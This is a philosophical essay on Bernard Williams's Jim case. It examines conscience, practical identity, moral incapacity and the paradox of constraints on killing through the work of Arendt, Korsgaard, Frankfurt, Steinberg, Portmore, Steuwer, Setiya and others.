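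Eichmann's case shows how little protection an ordinary conscience may offer. Mauss (2022), in *Hannah Arendt's Conception of Conscience*, recounts Arendt's claim that Eichmann's conscience worked as one would expect for about four weeks. During that time, he was ordered to send the first transport to Riga or Minsk, but he sent it to Lodz, where he knew the killing had not yet begun. After that, his conscience worked "the other way around". When Himmler ordered an end to the deportations in 1944, it was this order that seemed unlawful to Eichmann.

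Mauss argues that Arendt held two views of conscience. In her book on Eichmann, conscience is a set of feelings that people absorb from their society, so they can feel that they should kill if their society tells them to. In her later work, conscience is a by-product of thinking and always opposes evil. Mauss prefers the later view because it explains how Eichmann's thoughtlessness could have led to his crimes. On that view, Eichmann had no conscience, rather than a corrupted one.

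The later view makes conscience reliable but rare. It may also be impossible to refute, because if a murderer is at ease with himself, Arendt can always say that he has not really thought about what he did. That reply is plausible for a bureaucrat who hid behind his orders, but less so for a fanatic who has spent years working out why his victims deserve to die and would happily discuss it with himself or anyone else.

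Arendt did consider someone who knowingly prefers bad company. *Beyond Bluebeard* (Walsh, 2015) quotes her reply to the unlikely person who would choose to live with Bluebeard, the wife-murderer of the folk tale. She said that all we could do is make sure he never comes near us, so she had no argument to offer him. But his future wives would have as strong a claim not to be murdered as anyone else, which supports Nagel's view that the basic reason against murder does not depend on the murderer's relationship with himself.

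Arendt also doubted what conscience could do in public life. In her essay on civil disobedience, she says that conscience only tells people what not to do, and that it differs from one person to the next. She quotes a comparison between Martin Luther King and Ross Barnett, the governor of Mississippi, who was also sincere in his convictions and willing to go to jail for them. If breaking the law were simply a matter of individual conscience, it would be hard to say why King was in a better position than Barnett.

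She also complained that conscience "trembles for the individual self and its integrity" and not for the world. Her example was Henry David Thoreau, who spent a night in jail for refusing to pay tax to a government that permitted slavery. He held that a man has no duty to devote himself to ending even an enormous wrong, but must at least wash his hands of it. Arendt thought that what matters politically is that someone has done a wrong, not whether it is better to do wrong or to suffer it. In *Truth and Politics*, she wrote that Socrates' claim is "not true at all" for a citizen concerned with the public welfare.

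She still thought that conscience could matter a great deal in an emergency. *Our Concern With Ourselves* (Berkowitz, 2026) explains that she meant times when everybody else is swept along without thinking. Someone who stops to think then stands out by refusing to join in, and the refusal becomes a kind of action. Jim's emergency is different. The villagers begging him to shoot are still thinking about what killing is, and he cannot assume that consulting his conscience will show him something they have missed.

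## Practical identity and acts a person cannot do

Jim might listen to everything the villagers say, consult his conscience and tell them that he can't shoot. He would be saying that shooting is not one of his options, and if that is true, he has nothing to weigh. This differs from offering them a reason against shooting to compare with nineteen lives.

Philosophers have explained such limits in two main ways. Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher who builds on Kant, argues that our idea of who we are gives us our reasons for acting and forbids some acts unconditionally. Harry Frankfurt and Bernard Williams thought that a person's character can make an act, such as shooting someone, impossible for him even when he has a gun and knows how to use it.

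### Korsgaard's argument

Korsgaard starts from the fact that people can question their own impulses. A hungry dog that smells meat will eat it. A hungry woman can ask herself whether she should, and once she has asked, her hunger doesn't settle the matter. She needs a reason. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. Because we can step back from our impulses, we need reasons in order to act.
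2. We decide which impulses to treat as reasons by asking what fits our *practical identities*. These are descriptions, such as "mother" or "doctor", under which we value ourselves and find our lives worth living.
3. Practical identities also create obligations, because they rule things out. A psychiatrist does not repeat what her patients tell her.
4. Someone who violates one of her deepest identities is no longer the person she valued being. For practical purposes, Korsgaard thinks, this is as bad as death or worse, so the obligation not to do it is unconditional.
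5. We could give up almost any of these identities, but not all of them at once, because we would then have no reason to do anything.
6. We need practical identities because we are human beings, who cannot act without reasons. So anyone who values any of her identities must also value her own humanity.
7. Reasons are not private, so she must value other people's humanity too.

To support the last step, Korsgaard imagines a man tormenting a stranger, who asks how he would like it if someone did that to him. The tormentor would resent it and think that the other person was obligated to stop. If he thinks so just because he is a person, he has to admit that the stranger can say the same. According to Brown, in *Kantian Constructivism and the Normativity of Practical Identities*, Thomas Nagel objected that an egoist can go on valuing only himself without believing in the kind of private reasons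 that Korsgaard attacks.

Step 4 seems to support Jim's refusal. If he values himself as a man who does not kill, then shooting would destroy the life he finds worth living, whatever else it achieved. But step 7 gives the prisoners a claim on him as well. Korsgaard thinks we give people a reason to stop merely by calling their names in the street, and here twenty men are begging for their lives. She does not say how to settle conflicts between obligations, so her argument can explain why Jim feels he must not shoot, but it doesn't show that he is right.

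Brown thinks the argument already fails at step 6. He describes Miguel, a Catholic doctor and patriot whose new priest preaches against euthanasia and nationalism. Miguel can't accept this as a doctor or as a patriot, and within six months he has lost his faith. He has judged one of his identities by the others, without asking what he values simply as a human being. Brown adds that even if we can never escape our humanity, we need not rank it above everything else. A man can never stop being his parents' son, but he may care more about being a father. Jim could then admit that he values humanity and still put his refusal to kill first.

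### Cohen's Mafioso

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen tested the argument on an idealised Mafioso whose identity requires him to kill. The Mafioso lives by a code of strength and honour, and does not believe in treating others as he would like them to treat him. When he has to do something hideous and is tempted to run away, he steels himself with the thought that he could not live with himself if he ran. If practical identities create obligations, he seems to be obliged to kill for the same reason that Jim is obliged not to.

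The committed Nazi raises the same difficulty for integrity, but Korsgaard can appeal to the later steps of her argument. She rejects as too easy the reply that the Mafioso only *feels* obliged to kill, because he has made the code his own law and it binds him until he makes another. But she says that if he kept asking why it matters to be strong and honourable, he would find that it matters only because his humanity does. That would commit him to valuing everybody's humanity, and so to leaving the Mafia. She thinks his duty to be good is deeper than his obligation to the code.

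Velleman argues in *Self to Self* that if the code gives the Mafioso real reasons, as this reply allows, then he has real reasons to kill anyone who threatens the mob. His humanity gives him a reason to stop being a Mafioso, but he can't do that in an evening, so tonight his reasons may on balance favour murder. Velleman is willing to accept this. He compares the Mafioso to someone who wants both great wealth and a simple life, and who may choose sensibly each day although it is irrational to hold on to both goals. Similarly, the Mafioso's act can be rational although it is irrational to be the sort of person he is.

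Korsgaard may not have to concede so much. In *Deep Reflection*, Mitchell-Yellin (2016) argues that Cohen and Velleman both overlook the role of inadequate reflection in immoral acts, and that Velleman reads his own view of human agency into Korsgaard's. On this defence, a Mafioso who reflected enough would see that he must not kill.

Even if that is true, it seems an odd explanation of why he must not. The shopkeeper he is about to shoot can object that he will lose his life, and this objection is just as good if the Mafioso never thinks about his identity. Cohen also pointed out that doing wrong often doesn't threaten a person's identity. Downing explains in a blog post on the exchange that a man may typically do things he considers wrong. A father who shouts at his children every evening can know that he shouldn't, and he doesn't become a different person by doing it again.

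Jim has a further problem, because he is both a man who does not kill and a man who helps people in danger, and here the two identities conflict. O'Shea argues in *A Law of One's Own* that Korsgaard cannot adequately justify the standards people use to choose among their practical identities. Without such standards, Jim can know that he has both identities and still not know which one to act on.

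### Three meanings of "I can't"

Frankfurt and Williams were less concerned with where obligations come from than with what it is like to reach a limit on what one can do. The standard example is Martin Luther, who is supposed to have told the Diet of Worms in 1521, "Here I stand, I can do no other." Luther was able to speak the words that would have retracted his teachings, but he could not bring himself to say them.

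Someone under what Frankfurt called *volitional necessity* is unwilling to do a thing and also unwilling to change that. The second condition distinguishes him from an addict who can't refuse a drug but wishes he could. Frankfurt called the acts such a person cannot will *unthinkable* for him. He gave the example of a mother who decides after careful thought that it would be best to give up her child for adoption. When the moment comes, she can't go through with it. She has learned something about how much she cares, though she has found no mistake in her reasoning.

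When Jim says that he can't shoot, he may only be reporting a decision, as a woman does when she says she can't come to dinner because she has promised to help a friend move house. She could come, but has decided not to. If this is what Jim means, the villagers can try to change his mind.

He may instead have a psychological block. He agrees that he should shoot and raises the rifle, but he can't pull the trigger, like someone terrified of heights who can't walk across a safe bridge. Arguments won't help because he already accepts them.

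Or he may be describing what Williams called a *moral incapacity*. He takes the offer seriously, tries to see himself accepting it and discovers that he can't. He is physically able to fire, but he cannot seriously intend to. The incapacity partly resembles a decision, because it depends on what he thinks of the act, but it is also a discovery, because he finds the limit while deliberating and cannot remove it just by choosing again.

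If Jim means this, "I can't" is the conclusion of his deliberation rather than a reason he started from. If the prisoners asked him why he can't, he would have to tell them what he finds so terrible about shooting one of them, and they could question his answer.

### Bribes and nineteen lives

Williams wrote that moral incapacities "are meant to be proof against rewards". If Jim shoots as soon as the captain offers him a gold watch, he was never morally incapable of shooting. Steinberg's *Integrity as Incentive-Insensitivity* (2024) develops this remark into an account of what it takes to make a commitment part of oneself.

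Steinberg distinguishes two kinds of reason for having an attitude. An *object-given* reason concerns what the attitude is about, while a *state-given* reason concerns what a person would gain by having it. Photographs from space are an object-given reason to believe that the Earth is round. If somebody offers you a fortune to believe that it is flat, you have a state-given reason to do so, and you might sensibly hire a hypnotist to make you believe it.

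On Steinberg's account, nobody can sensibly treat a self-defining commitment in this way. Luther would have an excellent reason to change his mind if God revealed to him that the Catholic Church was right, but no reason to do so if the Emperor offered to make him Pope. If he had accepted the offer, he would have shown that the commitment was never part of who he was. Williams held that rewards cannot move such a person to act against his commitment, and Steinberg adds that they cannot justify him in even reconsidering it.

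This claim is partly true by definition, which makes it hard to apply in advance. Jim may sincerely believe that no amount of money would get him to shoot, when in fact he has just never been offered enough.

Steinberg allows one exception. If one of a person's deepest commitments requires what another rules out, he has a good reason to reconsider at least one of them. Steinberg uses this to explain why threats can work. If the Emperor threatened to torture Luther's family, the threat would work because Luther was also committed to protecting them. Williams thought instead that a terrible enough threat might make someone do what he is morally incapable of doing, but that he would then no longer be acting from his own character.

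The captain's offer resembles a bribe in that he promises Jim something in return for a killing. It differs because the nineteen lives he offers to spare are the only reason to think that shooting a bound man might be acceptable, whereas a bribe such as a gold watch would have no bearing on that question.

If Jim hates killing because he values people's lives, he would serve that commitment by saving nineteen of them. Steinberg discusses a similar case in which God promises that your children will have long and happy lives if you stop loving them. You could accept without selling out, because you would be getting what you wanted for them. Steinberg thinks it would be "rather vain and self-centered" to ignore what a commitment requires just to remain a committed person.

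Jim may instead be committed to never killing anyone himself. Saving nineteen lives would not serve that commitment. But if he is a decent man, he is probably also committed to helping people in mortal danger, and Steinberg's exception applies because the captain has brought the two commitments into conflict. The lives would be a mere incentive only for someone who did not care about the prisoners, and such a person would have little reason to want what the captain was offering.

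Even money isn't always a bribe in this sense. Suppose the captain will free nobody and will have one particular prisoner shot whatever Jim does, but he offers to pay Jim to shoot the man, and the money would buy medicine that would save nineteen sick children. If Jim shoots the man and buys the medicine, he may be making a terrible mistake, but he has not sold his principles, as he would have if he had shot the man to buy a house.

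Steinberg's account therefore explains why we would despise Jim for killing a man to get a watch, but it doesn't support refusing to consider the captain's actual offer. Jim might reconsider and find that he still can't shoot.

### Is he excused?

If Jim tries to fire and his finger freezes, nobody can reasonably blame him. His failure is a misfortune for him and for the nineteen men he fails to save. But if he offers this as an excuse, he admits that he should have fired.

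A moral incapacity doesn't excuse someone, because we can still judge the character that makes the act impossible for him. Suppose a racist on a beach can't bring himself to give a drowned black child mouth-to-mouth resuscitation. He may be entirely sincere, and his inability may go as deep as Luther's, but that only makes us think worse of him, since his contempt for the child is what stops him.

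Jim's character is much better. We want our neighbours to find it nearly impossible to shoot a man who is tied to a wall. But his incapacity does not justify him either. If it would be wrong to shoot, he is justified in refusing, and he would be equally justified if he were able to shoot and chose not to. If he ought to shoot, he has failed the prisoners, and they could complain even if they pitied him, though his failure comes from a trait that we would not want him to lack.

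Like the mother in Frankfurt's example, Jim might believe that he ought to act, find it unthinkable, and have no wish to overcome his inability. Sometimes we should trust such an incapacity more than the argument for acting. The mother may have underestimated how much her child needs her, and a soldier who has talked himself into killing a family may be lucky to find that he can't do it. To trust his incapacity for this reason, Jim would have to suspect a similar mistake in the case for shooting, which is hard when the man he would shoot is about to die anyway and is asking him to accept the offer.

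### Could Jim have reason to change himself?

Suppose the captain gives Jim an hour to think, and a doctor in the town offers him a drug that would dull his horror of killing until the evening. If Jim only has a psychological block, he should be grateful for the drug. If shooting is unthinkable for him in Frankfurt's sense, he will not want it, because he does not want to become willing to shoot. But he may still have a reason to take it. The parent in Steinberg's example has a reason, for the children's sake, to stop loving them. If Jim values people's lives, he seems to have a similar reason to lose his horror for a few hours.

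Jim can't answer this by repeating that he is unable to shoot, since the drug would make him able. He has to explain why he won't take it. His best explanation is that taking a drug in order to kill a man is the first step in killing him, so if the killing would be wrong, taking the drug would be too. This is a good answer, but it now relies on the wrongness of the killing rather than on his inability to shoot.

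He might also worry that the drugged man who pulled the trigger would not really be him. Korsgaard discusses Derek Parfit's example of a Russian nobleman who plans to make a fortune and give it away. He expects to lose his ideals as he grows richer, so he asks his wife to make sure the money goes to the needy even if he later protests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Korsgaard objects that he is treating his future self as a stranger. She thinks he should act on a principle that he can endorse now and trust himself to endorse later.

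By this standard, Jim can take the drug without being divided against himself. If he thinks before taking it that he ought to save the nineteen, and still thinks so when it has worn off, he has acted on the same principle throughout. But if he expects to be appalled afterward by what he did and to believe it was wrong, he would be using the drug to overrule his own judgment.

### Strong identities and good judgment

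Recent work on conscience gives some reason to doubt that an act is more likely to be wrong the more certain someone is that he could never do it. *Self-narratives*, the stories people tell about who they are, tend to be self-fulfilling. McConnell (2016), in *Narrative Self-Constitution and Recovery from Addiction*, calls this their momentum and argues that it can keep people addicted as well as help them recover. A man who sees his life as a series of failed attempts to stop drinking will find it easy to fail again.

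*Self-narrative implications for moral self-governance and conscience* (2025) applies the idea to morality. Other theorists have said that a strong conscience reflects the moral values a person has absorbed. The paper argues that it also reflects the momentum of the stories that contain those values. On this view, two people could be equally convinced that lying is wrong, but the one who has always thought of herself as the honest member of the family would find it harder to lie.

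Velleman describes an experiment consistent with this account. Psychologists gave people a clerical task and then suggested descriptions of what they had been doing, some altruistic ("aiding the experimenter") and others self-interested ("earning extra credit"). People who had thought of the task only as making marks on paper were more likely to adopt the suggested descriptions. They then showed a greater preference for future studies advertised in similar terms. Choosing between psychology studies is very different from deciding whether to kill. The process also worked equally well for helpfulness and self-interest, and Velleman notes that it can lead to immoral as well as moral behaviour.

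The Mafioso's self-narrative may therefore have as much momentum as Jim's. People are also bad at telling these stories accurately. *Morality is nothing but a story we tell ourselves*, an essay in IAI's philosophy magazine, calls self-narratives "notoriously unreliable". Jim may have thought of himself as gentle for thirty years without ever having to choose between being gentle and saving somebody's life. The strength of his "I can't" would then show how long he has believed the story, but not that the story is a good guide to what he should do in the square.

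A strong identity can still be evidence. *Self-narrative implications for moral self-governance and conscience* recommends that people work on their stories with others, who will sometimes challenge them. If Jim has spent years arguing about violence with people who disagreed with him, and has changed his mind when they were right, his inability to shoot deserves more trust than if he has only admired his own gentleness. The people challenging Jim have very good reasons, unlike the neighbours of Arendt's refusers, and to answer them he has to explain why it would be wrong to shoot one man who will otherwise die with the rest.

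## Constraints on killing and whose killings they count

Jim might answer that he refuses because killing an innocent person wrongs that person, whatever the killing would make of Jim. This answer is much stronger in the case of the sixth victim than in the case of the captain's prisoner, so suppose that Jim can stop the five murderers by killing the sixth person.

A different problem for his answer is that the five are innocent too, and the murderers will wrong each of them just as badly. If wronging someone by killing him is so terrible, Jim should apparently want it to happen once rather than five times.

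### The paradox of constraints

The American philosopher Robert Nozick raised this problem against his own view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He held that people's rights are *side constraints*, which limit what anyone may do to them in pursuit of any goal. But he saw that someone who cares about rights might instead want to minimize violations of them, a position he called a "utilitarianism of rights". Steuwer (2020) remarks in *One-by-One* that respect for side constraints can then look almost like a fetish. Jim, for example, would stand by out of respect for the right to life while murderers violated it five times.

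Nozick defended constraints on killing on the grounds that people live separate lives. A woman can sensibly have a painful operation to avoid worse pain later, because she gets the benefit herself. If Jim kills the sixth person, that man gets nothing in return, and no larger being loses one life and gains five. This is a good reason not to treat a group of people as one person. But each of the five would also lose the only life he has, so it does not explain why Jim should spare the sixth person rather than save them.

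In *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, Scheffler asks how it can be rational to forbid an objectionable act when doing it would minimise the number of equally objectionable acts and change nothing else that matters. He traces the puzzle to the rule, which people follow everywhere else, that you should normally choose whichever option better achieves your goal. For example, a surgeon who hates amputations will still amputate one toe to save the other four.

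Scheffler was replying to Philippa Foot, who had tried to dissolve the paradox. Foot thought we can ask which outcome is better when we are free to act from benevolence, as when a rescuer could save either a larger or a smaller group. But she thought it makes no clear sense to ask whether an act would make the world better when justice forbids it. Scheffler answered that non-consequentialists ask this all the time, and that the puzzle does not depend on the question. He argued that the puzzle arises as long as fewer murders will happen if Jim kills and it would be preferable for no murders to happen at all.

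Scheffler thought that a defender of constraints could either reconcile them with ordinary goal-directed rationality or show that this kind of rationality has limits. Philosophers who take the first approach usually say that Jim should have a different goal from everyone else.

### My killings and yours

Portmore (2021), in *Consequentializing Constraints*, holds that an act is permissible if the agent has no alternative whose outcome he ought to prefer. People need not all prefer the same outcomes. A father should want his own daughter rescued rather than a stranger, even if rescuing the stranger would be slightly better for the world. Likewise, Jim should care more about not murdering anyone himself than about there being fewer murders. Given what he ought to want, he does best by refusing, so his refusal no longer seems irrational.

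This gives "that I not kill" a weight separate from how Jim would feel afterwards or what he would think of himself. The weight is limited, and Portmore thinks Jim should commit the murder if it is the only way to prevent, say, hundreds of others. Roman Catholic moral theology, by contrast, has traditionally never allowed the intentional killing of an innocent person, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2011). Portmore can allow exceptions easily because one aim can always outweigh another, whereas someone who believes in side constraints has to write each exception into the prohibition.

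It would be simpler if everyone could share a single ranking of outcomes and still have reason not to kill. Mark Schroeder invented a case to show why this seems impossible. Hans, Franz and Jens must each decide whether to kill one innocent person, and whoever kills prevents the other two from killing. Write *H* for the outcome in which only Hans kills, *J&F* for the outcome in which Jens and Franz both kill, and so on. Someone who accepts a constraint on killing, and also thinks that more killing is worse, has to say four things:

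1. *J* is better than *J&F*, because one killing is better than the same killing plus another.
2. *J&F* is better than *H*, because Hans must not kill to stop the other two.
3. *H* is better than *H&F*, again because one killing is better than two.
4. *H&F* is better than *J*, because Jens must not kill to stop the other two.

The list goes in a circle, from *J* through *J&F*, *H* and *H&F* back to *J*, which implies that *J* is better than itself. The contradiction disappears if each man has his own ranking. *J&F* is better than *H* from Hans's point of view, and *H&F* is better than *J* from Jens's. These claims conflict no more than the wishes of two fathers who each want their own daughter rescued.

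But it is unclear what "better from where Hans stands" means. If it meant better *for* Hans, as a longer holiday might be, morality would be a kind of selfishness. Portmore takes it to mean that Hans has more reason to prefer that outcome. Critics reply that this gives up what made consequentialism attractive, because it is much easier to see how doing what is "best relative to me" could be wrong than how doing what is best could be.

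Nathan Howard tries to do without relative value in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*. His example is Lois Lane, who has just learned that aliens are about to destroy the world and whose phone has only enough battery for one call. She doesn't know that Clark Kent is Superman. The same man will come whichever number she dials, but she should obviously call Superman rather than Clark. Her decision depends on how she thinks of the outcomes, and she thinks of this one outcome in two ways.

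According to Howard, "I kill someone" and "Franz kills someone" can likewise count as different outcomes even when they describe the same event. Only Franz can face the first, because nobody else can think of Franz as "I". Everyone can then share this ranking, from best to worst:

- One other person kills.
- Two other people kill.
- I myself kill.

A bystander will prefer one killing to two, but Hans, Franz and Jens will each prefer that the other two kill. There is no circle, because the outcome Hans must avoid is not among the choices of Jens or Franz.

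Howard admits it is odd for a killing to be worse when described in the first person. He compares outcomes to paintings, since two paintings of the same landscape can differ in beauty. He claims to show only that the ranking is coherent and leaves open whether we should accept it.

Howard's proposal may be the most exact version of the thought "I would be a killer", and it shows what is strange about that thought. Suppose Jim is watching live video of a man with his hand on a lever that will kill one person and save five others from being murdered. Jim hopes the man will pull it, then realises that the hand is his own. On Howard's ranking, the outcome Jim was hoping for is now worse than the five murders, although nothing has changed for the person who would die.

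### What the victim could complain about

Eric Mack made a similar objection to Nagel's later work, which explained constraints by how especially bad a killing is for the killer. Suppose Brown could kill one bystander to stop someone else from killing two. In *Consequentialism, Agent-Relativity, and Moral Side-Constraints*, Mack grants that this badness might explain why Brown is squeamish, but argues that it does not explain why Brown would *wrong* the bystander or how the bystander could have a right against him. Frances Kamm also argues that the constraint must come from the victim. On her view, people are to some degree *inviolable*, and the sixth person is special only because his right is the one Jim comes up against.

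Portmore agrees that the constraint is grounded in the victim. People deserve respect, so we should aim never to treat them merely as means, and this aim determines which outcomes we should prefer. On his definition, Jim treats a person merely as a means if he uses them for some purpose without their free and informed consent, and they could reasonably refuse it. A person can reasonably refuse if their own reasons against the treatment are at least as strong as anyone else's reasons for it.

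This test gives different results for the two victims. The sixth person would lose his whole life, and none of the five stands to lose more, so he can reasonably refuse. The captain's prisoner would lose a few minutes of life, while each of the others would lose perhaps forty years. Unless the prisoner has some other ground for refusing, Jim would not be treating him merely as a means by shooting him.

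Portmore's answer largely meets Mack's objection, but it gives Jim's identity a smaller role in explaining why he must not kill. If Jim must spare the sixth person because he owes that person respect, the fact that the killing would be his own determines only whose duty it is. Nagel had already suggested something similar when he objected to explaining the wrongness of murder by the murderer's lost purity.

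Schuessler (2020), in *Why deontologists should reject agent-relative value and embrace agent-relative accountability*, thinks that defenders of constraints invite the charge of moral purity when they give outcomes a special value for the agent. On this view, truthfulness is equally valuable whoever is being truthful, but each person has different things to answer for. Schuessler compares us to managers in a firm who each look after one account. The money belongs to the firm, but each manager answers only for her own account. She must not run up serious losses on it to save her colleagues from larger ones. Just as she can work this way without thinking about her bonus, Jim can answer for his own killings without thinking about his purity.

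The comparison shows that someone can limit their responsibility without being vain. But a firm divides up its accounts because it expects to make more money that way. If a manager could save five accounts by sacrificing one, the owners would probably want her to. Schuessler denies that morality has such cases. He thinks the system of separate accounts best protects human freedom and dignity, so breaking its rules never makes the world better overall. However, it is unclear how the system protects the freedom and dignity of the five people whom Jim leaves to the murderers.

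In *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks a more basic question: does the difference between being killed and being left to die matter to the victim? Maria will die unless she gets to a hospital soon. In one version, she passes Wilfred, who is hurt and will die unless she stops to help him. In another, Wilfred is healthy but stuck on a narrow bridge, and she can reach the hospital only by running him over. It seems that she may drive on in the first version but must die rather than kill Wilfred in the second. Yet Wilfred objects only to dying, and he would give up nothing to be left to die instead of killed.

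Carlsmith finds it strange that Maria should have to die for this difference if it doesn't matter to Wilfred. The difference also doesn't seem to protect any interest that Maria would put above her life. It would be circular to answer that Wilfred cares about not being wronged, because the question is why killing him would be the greater wrong. Carlsmith accepts that a rule against killing may have great practical benefits, but he doubts that the distinction matters in itself. He suspects that the same doubt lies behind the paradox of constraints. If constraints protect victims' interests, the five have the same interests to protect as the one.

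The question is very hard to answer on behalf of the captain's prisoner, who seems to have no reason to hope that Pedro will be the one to shoot him. The sixth person can say more, because people care who decides what happens to their bodies as well as how long they live. If a surgeon takes a pint of blood from an unconscious patient and gives it to someone else, the patient may be no worse off a few days later, but she can still object that it was her blood and nobody asked her.

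Steuwer, drawing on Warren Quinn and Ronald Dworkin, argues that killing a person takes over this kind of decision, whereas letting him die does not. Dworkin compared people to swimmers in separate lanes, who must sometimes cross into another lane to help but have a much stricter duty not to cross and do harm. This gives the sixth person something to care about beyond the loss of his life, but it does not show that this concern outweighs five lives, and most of us would forgive the surgeon if the blood had saved five people.

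Steuwer's own defence of constraints starts from what each of the six could say to Jim. The sixth person could say, "You would be killing me." The five could say only that Jim failed to save them, since their complaint about being killed is against the murderers. Steuwer thinks the sixth person's complaint is more serious, and that Jim should act on it.

He supports this with a case adapted from Nagel. A driver is taking an injured stranger to hospital at night when her car breaks down. At a nearby house, a frightened grandmother locks herself in a room with the keys to the only other car, leaving her grandchild outside. The driver could twist the child's arm until the grandmother came out, but it seems she must not. Suppose instead that the car is running well, and as the driver passes the house she sees the grandmother about to twist the child's arm. It seems she need not stop, because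 the stranger is in much greater pain. The child would suffer equally in both cases, but could complain to the driver about the twisting in the first case and to the grandmother in the second.

Carlsmith suspects that any appeal to the relationship between killer and victim will also turn out to be circular. He has a point, since Steuwer needs the complaint against being killed to be the stronger one, and Steuwer's main evidence is that this fits our judgments about cases. But Steuwer lets Jim mention himself without being vain, because the sixth person's complaint would be against *Jim*, and Jim cannot describe it fully without saying so. A man who cared only about clean hands would refuse to kill even someone who wanted to die, although on Steuwer's view that person might have no complaint.

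### Killing now to avoid killing later

Kamm devised a case in which nobody else is to blame. Suppose Jim has planted a bomb that will kill five people. He repents, but he can now save them only by shooting a bystander and putting the body over the bomb. Nearly all philosophers who discuss this case think he must not shoot, though Ulrike Heuer argues that the constraint does not apply here.

If Jim says that he will not shoot because he won't be a killer of innocents, it matters a great deal what he means:

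| What Jim wants | If he shoots the bystander | If he lets the bomb go off | What he should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| To kill as few people as possible | He kills one | He has killed five | Shoot |
| Not to be a killer | He is a killer | He is a killer | Either |
| Not to kill anyone now | He fails | He succeeds | Refuse |
| Not to wrong the bystander | He fails | He succeeds | Refuse |

The first aim makes the bystander a means of improving Jim's record. The second is no better, because it treats "killer" as a label that a person either has or lacks. Jim will have that label whatever he does, so the second aim gives him no reason to spare the bystander. It would also give a man who murdered someone ten years ago no reason not to murder again.

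In *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology* (2019), Christa Johnson points out a gap in the agent-relative answer. Jim's responsibility for his own killings can explain why he should not kill one person to prevent *others* from killing five, but not what he should do when all the killings would be his own. Johnson rejects the view that he may then kill one person so that he kills fewer overall. She makes the constraint relative to time as well as to the agent, so that Jim should be concerned with not killing *now*.

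Steuwer thinks this gives the right answer for a weak reason. If Jim had poisoned five people and could make an antidote only from a sixth person's organs, he should not kill the sixth person even a moment after the poisoning. A gap of a year might seem important, but a moment cannot matter that much. Unlike the lives of two different people, Jim's yesterday and today are parts of the same life, and he is equally responsible for what he does on both days.

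Steuwer argues instead that Jim has already planted the bomb and can now choose only between killing the bystander and letting the five die. To support this, Steuwer imagines an attacker who has stabbed someone and now stands over her, wondering whether to give first aid. Someone who had not stabbed her but faced the same choice would be deciding whether to let her die, and so is the attacker. The attacker's decision will also determine whether the stabbing was a killing, but it is not a second stabbing.

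Jim does owe his victims more than he owes other people. If he could take only one injured person to hospital, he should choose someone he had injured over someone he had not. But special duties rarely entitle us to harm third parties. A woman who runs a waiting list for kidneys may not move her husband to the top, however much she owes him. Similarly, Jim's duty to the five people he has already tried to kill would be an odd reason for shooting the bystander.

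Portmore reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. By planting the bomb, Jim has already treated the five merely as means, and he cannot undo that, but he can still avoid treating the bystander that way. To show that this has nothing to do with clean hands, Portmore describes another case. You have given one man a double dose of a slow poison, and Yasmin has given two other people a single dose each. You then get enough antidote to save either your victim or both of hers. If you wanted the cleanest hands, you would save your own victim to avoid becoming a murderer. Portmore's view allows him to say that you should prefer to save the two.

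Someone who let two people die to avoid becoming a murderer would be doing what Steuwer calls keeping a scorecard. He would be asking what will be true of him afterwards, when he should be asking what to do. A defender of Jim's refusal therefore has to say that Jim is refusing to kill this bystander, rather than trying to limit how many people he has killed or to avoid becoming a murderer, and that he would have the same reason to refuse if he had killed before.

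The case changes if the other killings are still to come. Suppose Jim believes that he will murder five people next week unless he murders one today. Schuessler replies that a responsible person can always refrain next week as well, so Jim should murder nobody. If he really won't be able to refrain, because someone will drug him or he will lose his mind, he will not be accountable for what he does then. He is accountable for what he does today. (Schuessler suggests that he might have to kill himself before he becomes dangerous, though locking himself up would be a better start.)

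Portmore also thinks that Jim should refrain both times if he can. But he would allow someone to commit one murder to keep himself from committing dozens later, whereas it might take hundreds of murders by other people to justify it. It is hard to see how one could defend this to the victim, who is just as innocent in both cases but has less protection from someone who would otherwise commit more murders himself.

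Portmore uses a case about promises to argue that our own wrongs should count for more. Joe has promised to help Mark, Bill and Frank move house, and finds that he can help either Mark or the other two. Most people think he should break his promise to Mark. But if David had made the promises to Bill and Frank, Joe should not break his promise to Mark so that David could keep them. Portmore concludes that Joe should try to minimise his own broken promises. Steuwer's approach seems to explain the case equally well. If Joe made all three promises, the three men have the same kind of claim on him, and he can honour two claims or one. Bill and Frank have no such claim on Joe if David made the promises to them.

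Constraints may still be hard to state exactly. Hammerton (2017), in *Agent-Relativity and the Foundations of Moral Theory*, argues that anyone who tries will face one of three problems. Their theory may turn out to be consequentialism with agent-relative values. It may give no definite answer where common sense expects one. Or it may rule out adding up harms where most of us think we should. Steuwer comes close to the third problem, because he has Jim compare the bystander with each of the five separately. The bystander's complaint is stronger every time, and would be even if the bomb were about to kill five thousand.

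### What everyone else should hope for

Suppose Jim should not kill the sixth person. Kieran Setiya, whose case this is, thinks that in general we should not want others to cause harm that it would be wrong for them to cause. If he is right, everybody should prefer the five murders to Jim's killing. Jim's refusal would then have little to do with his identity, because a stranger reading about the case in a newspaper should also hope that he refuses.

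Perhaps killing one person to prevent other killings is especially bad, whoever does it. Portmore attributes a view like this to Setiya and Dougherty, and describes it as the aim of minimising such killings. He finds it implausible, partly because each of us should prefer that someone else do wrong rather than ourselves. The original puzzle also seems to return. Suppose five people are each about to kill someone to prevent other murders, and Jim can stop all five by killing one person himself. If he wants as few killings of this kind as possible, he should kill that person.

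Setiya recognizes that his position has the surprising implication that we should prefer even two ordinary murders to one killing that prevents five. He defends this by looking at the events in order. Before Jim does anything, five people are going to die unless someone wrongly kills a sixth. Setiya thinks that this is already as bad as if they were simply going to die, and that, ethically speaking, "the damage has been done". On this view, if Jim then kills, he makes the situation worse.

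Chappell argues in *The Cost of Constraints* that this defence refutes itself. If the damage has already been done, Jim achieves very little by saving the five. The full argument compares preferences, but it is easier to follow with numbers. Let an ordinary murder count as one unit of badness:

1. Five ordinary murders have a badness of 5, and six have a badness of 6.
2. If everyone should prefer that Jim refuse, killing the sixth person and saving the five must be worse than 5.
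3. Suppose that Jim kills the sixth person but his plan fails, so that all six die. This is no worse than six ordinary murders, since Jim at least meant well. Its badness is at most 6.
4. So the difference between Jim's success and his failure is less than 1.

But five lives depend on whether he succeeds. Once the sixth person is dead, any decent onlooker will hope desperately that the five survive, and the difference between success and failure should be about 5. Chappell concludes that people who accept constraints because killing is so serious cannot take five killings seriously.

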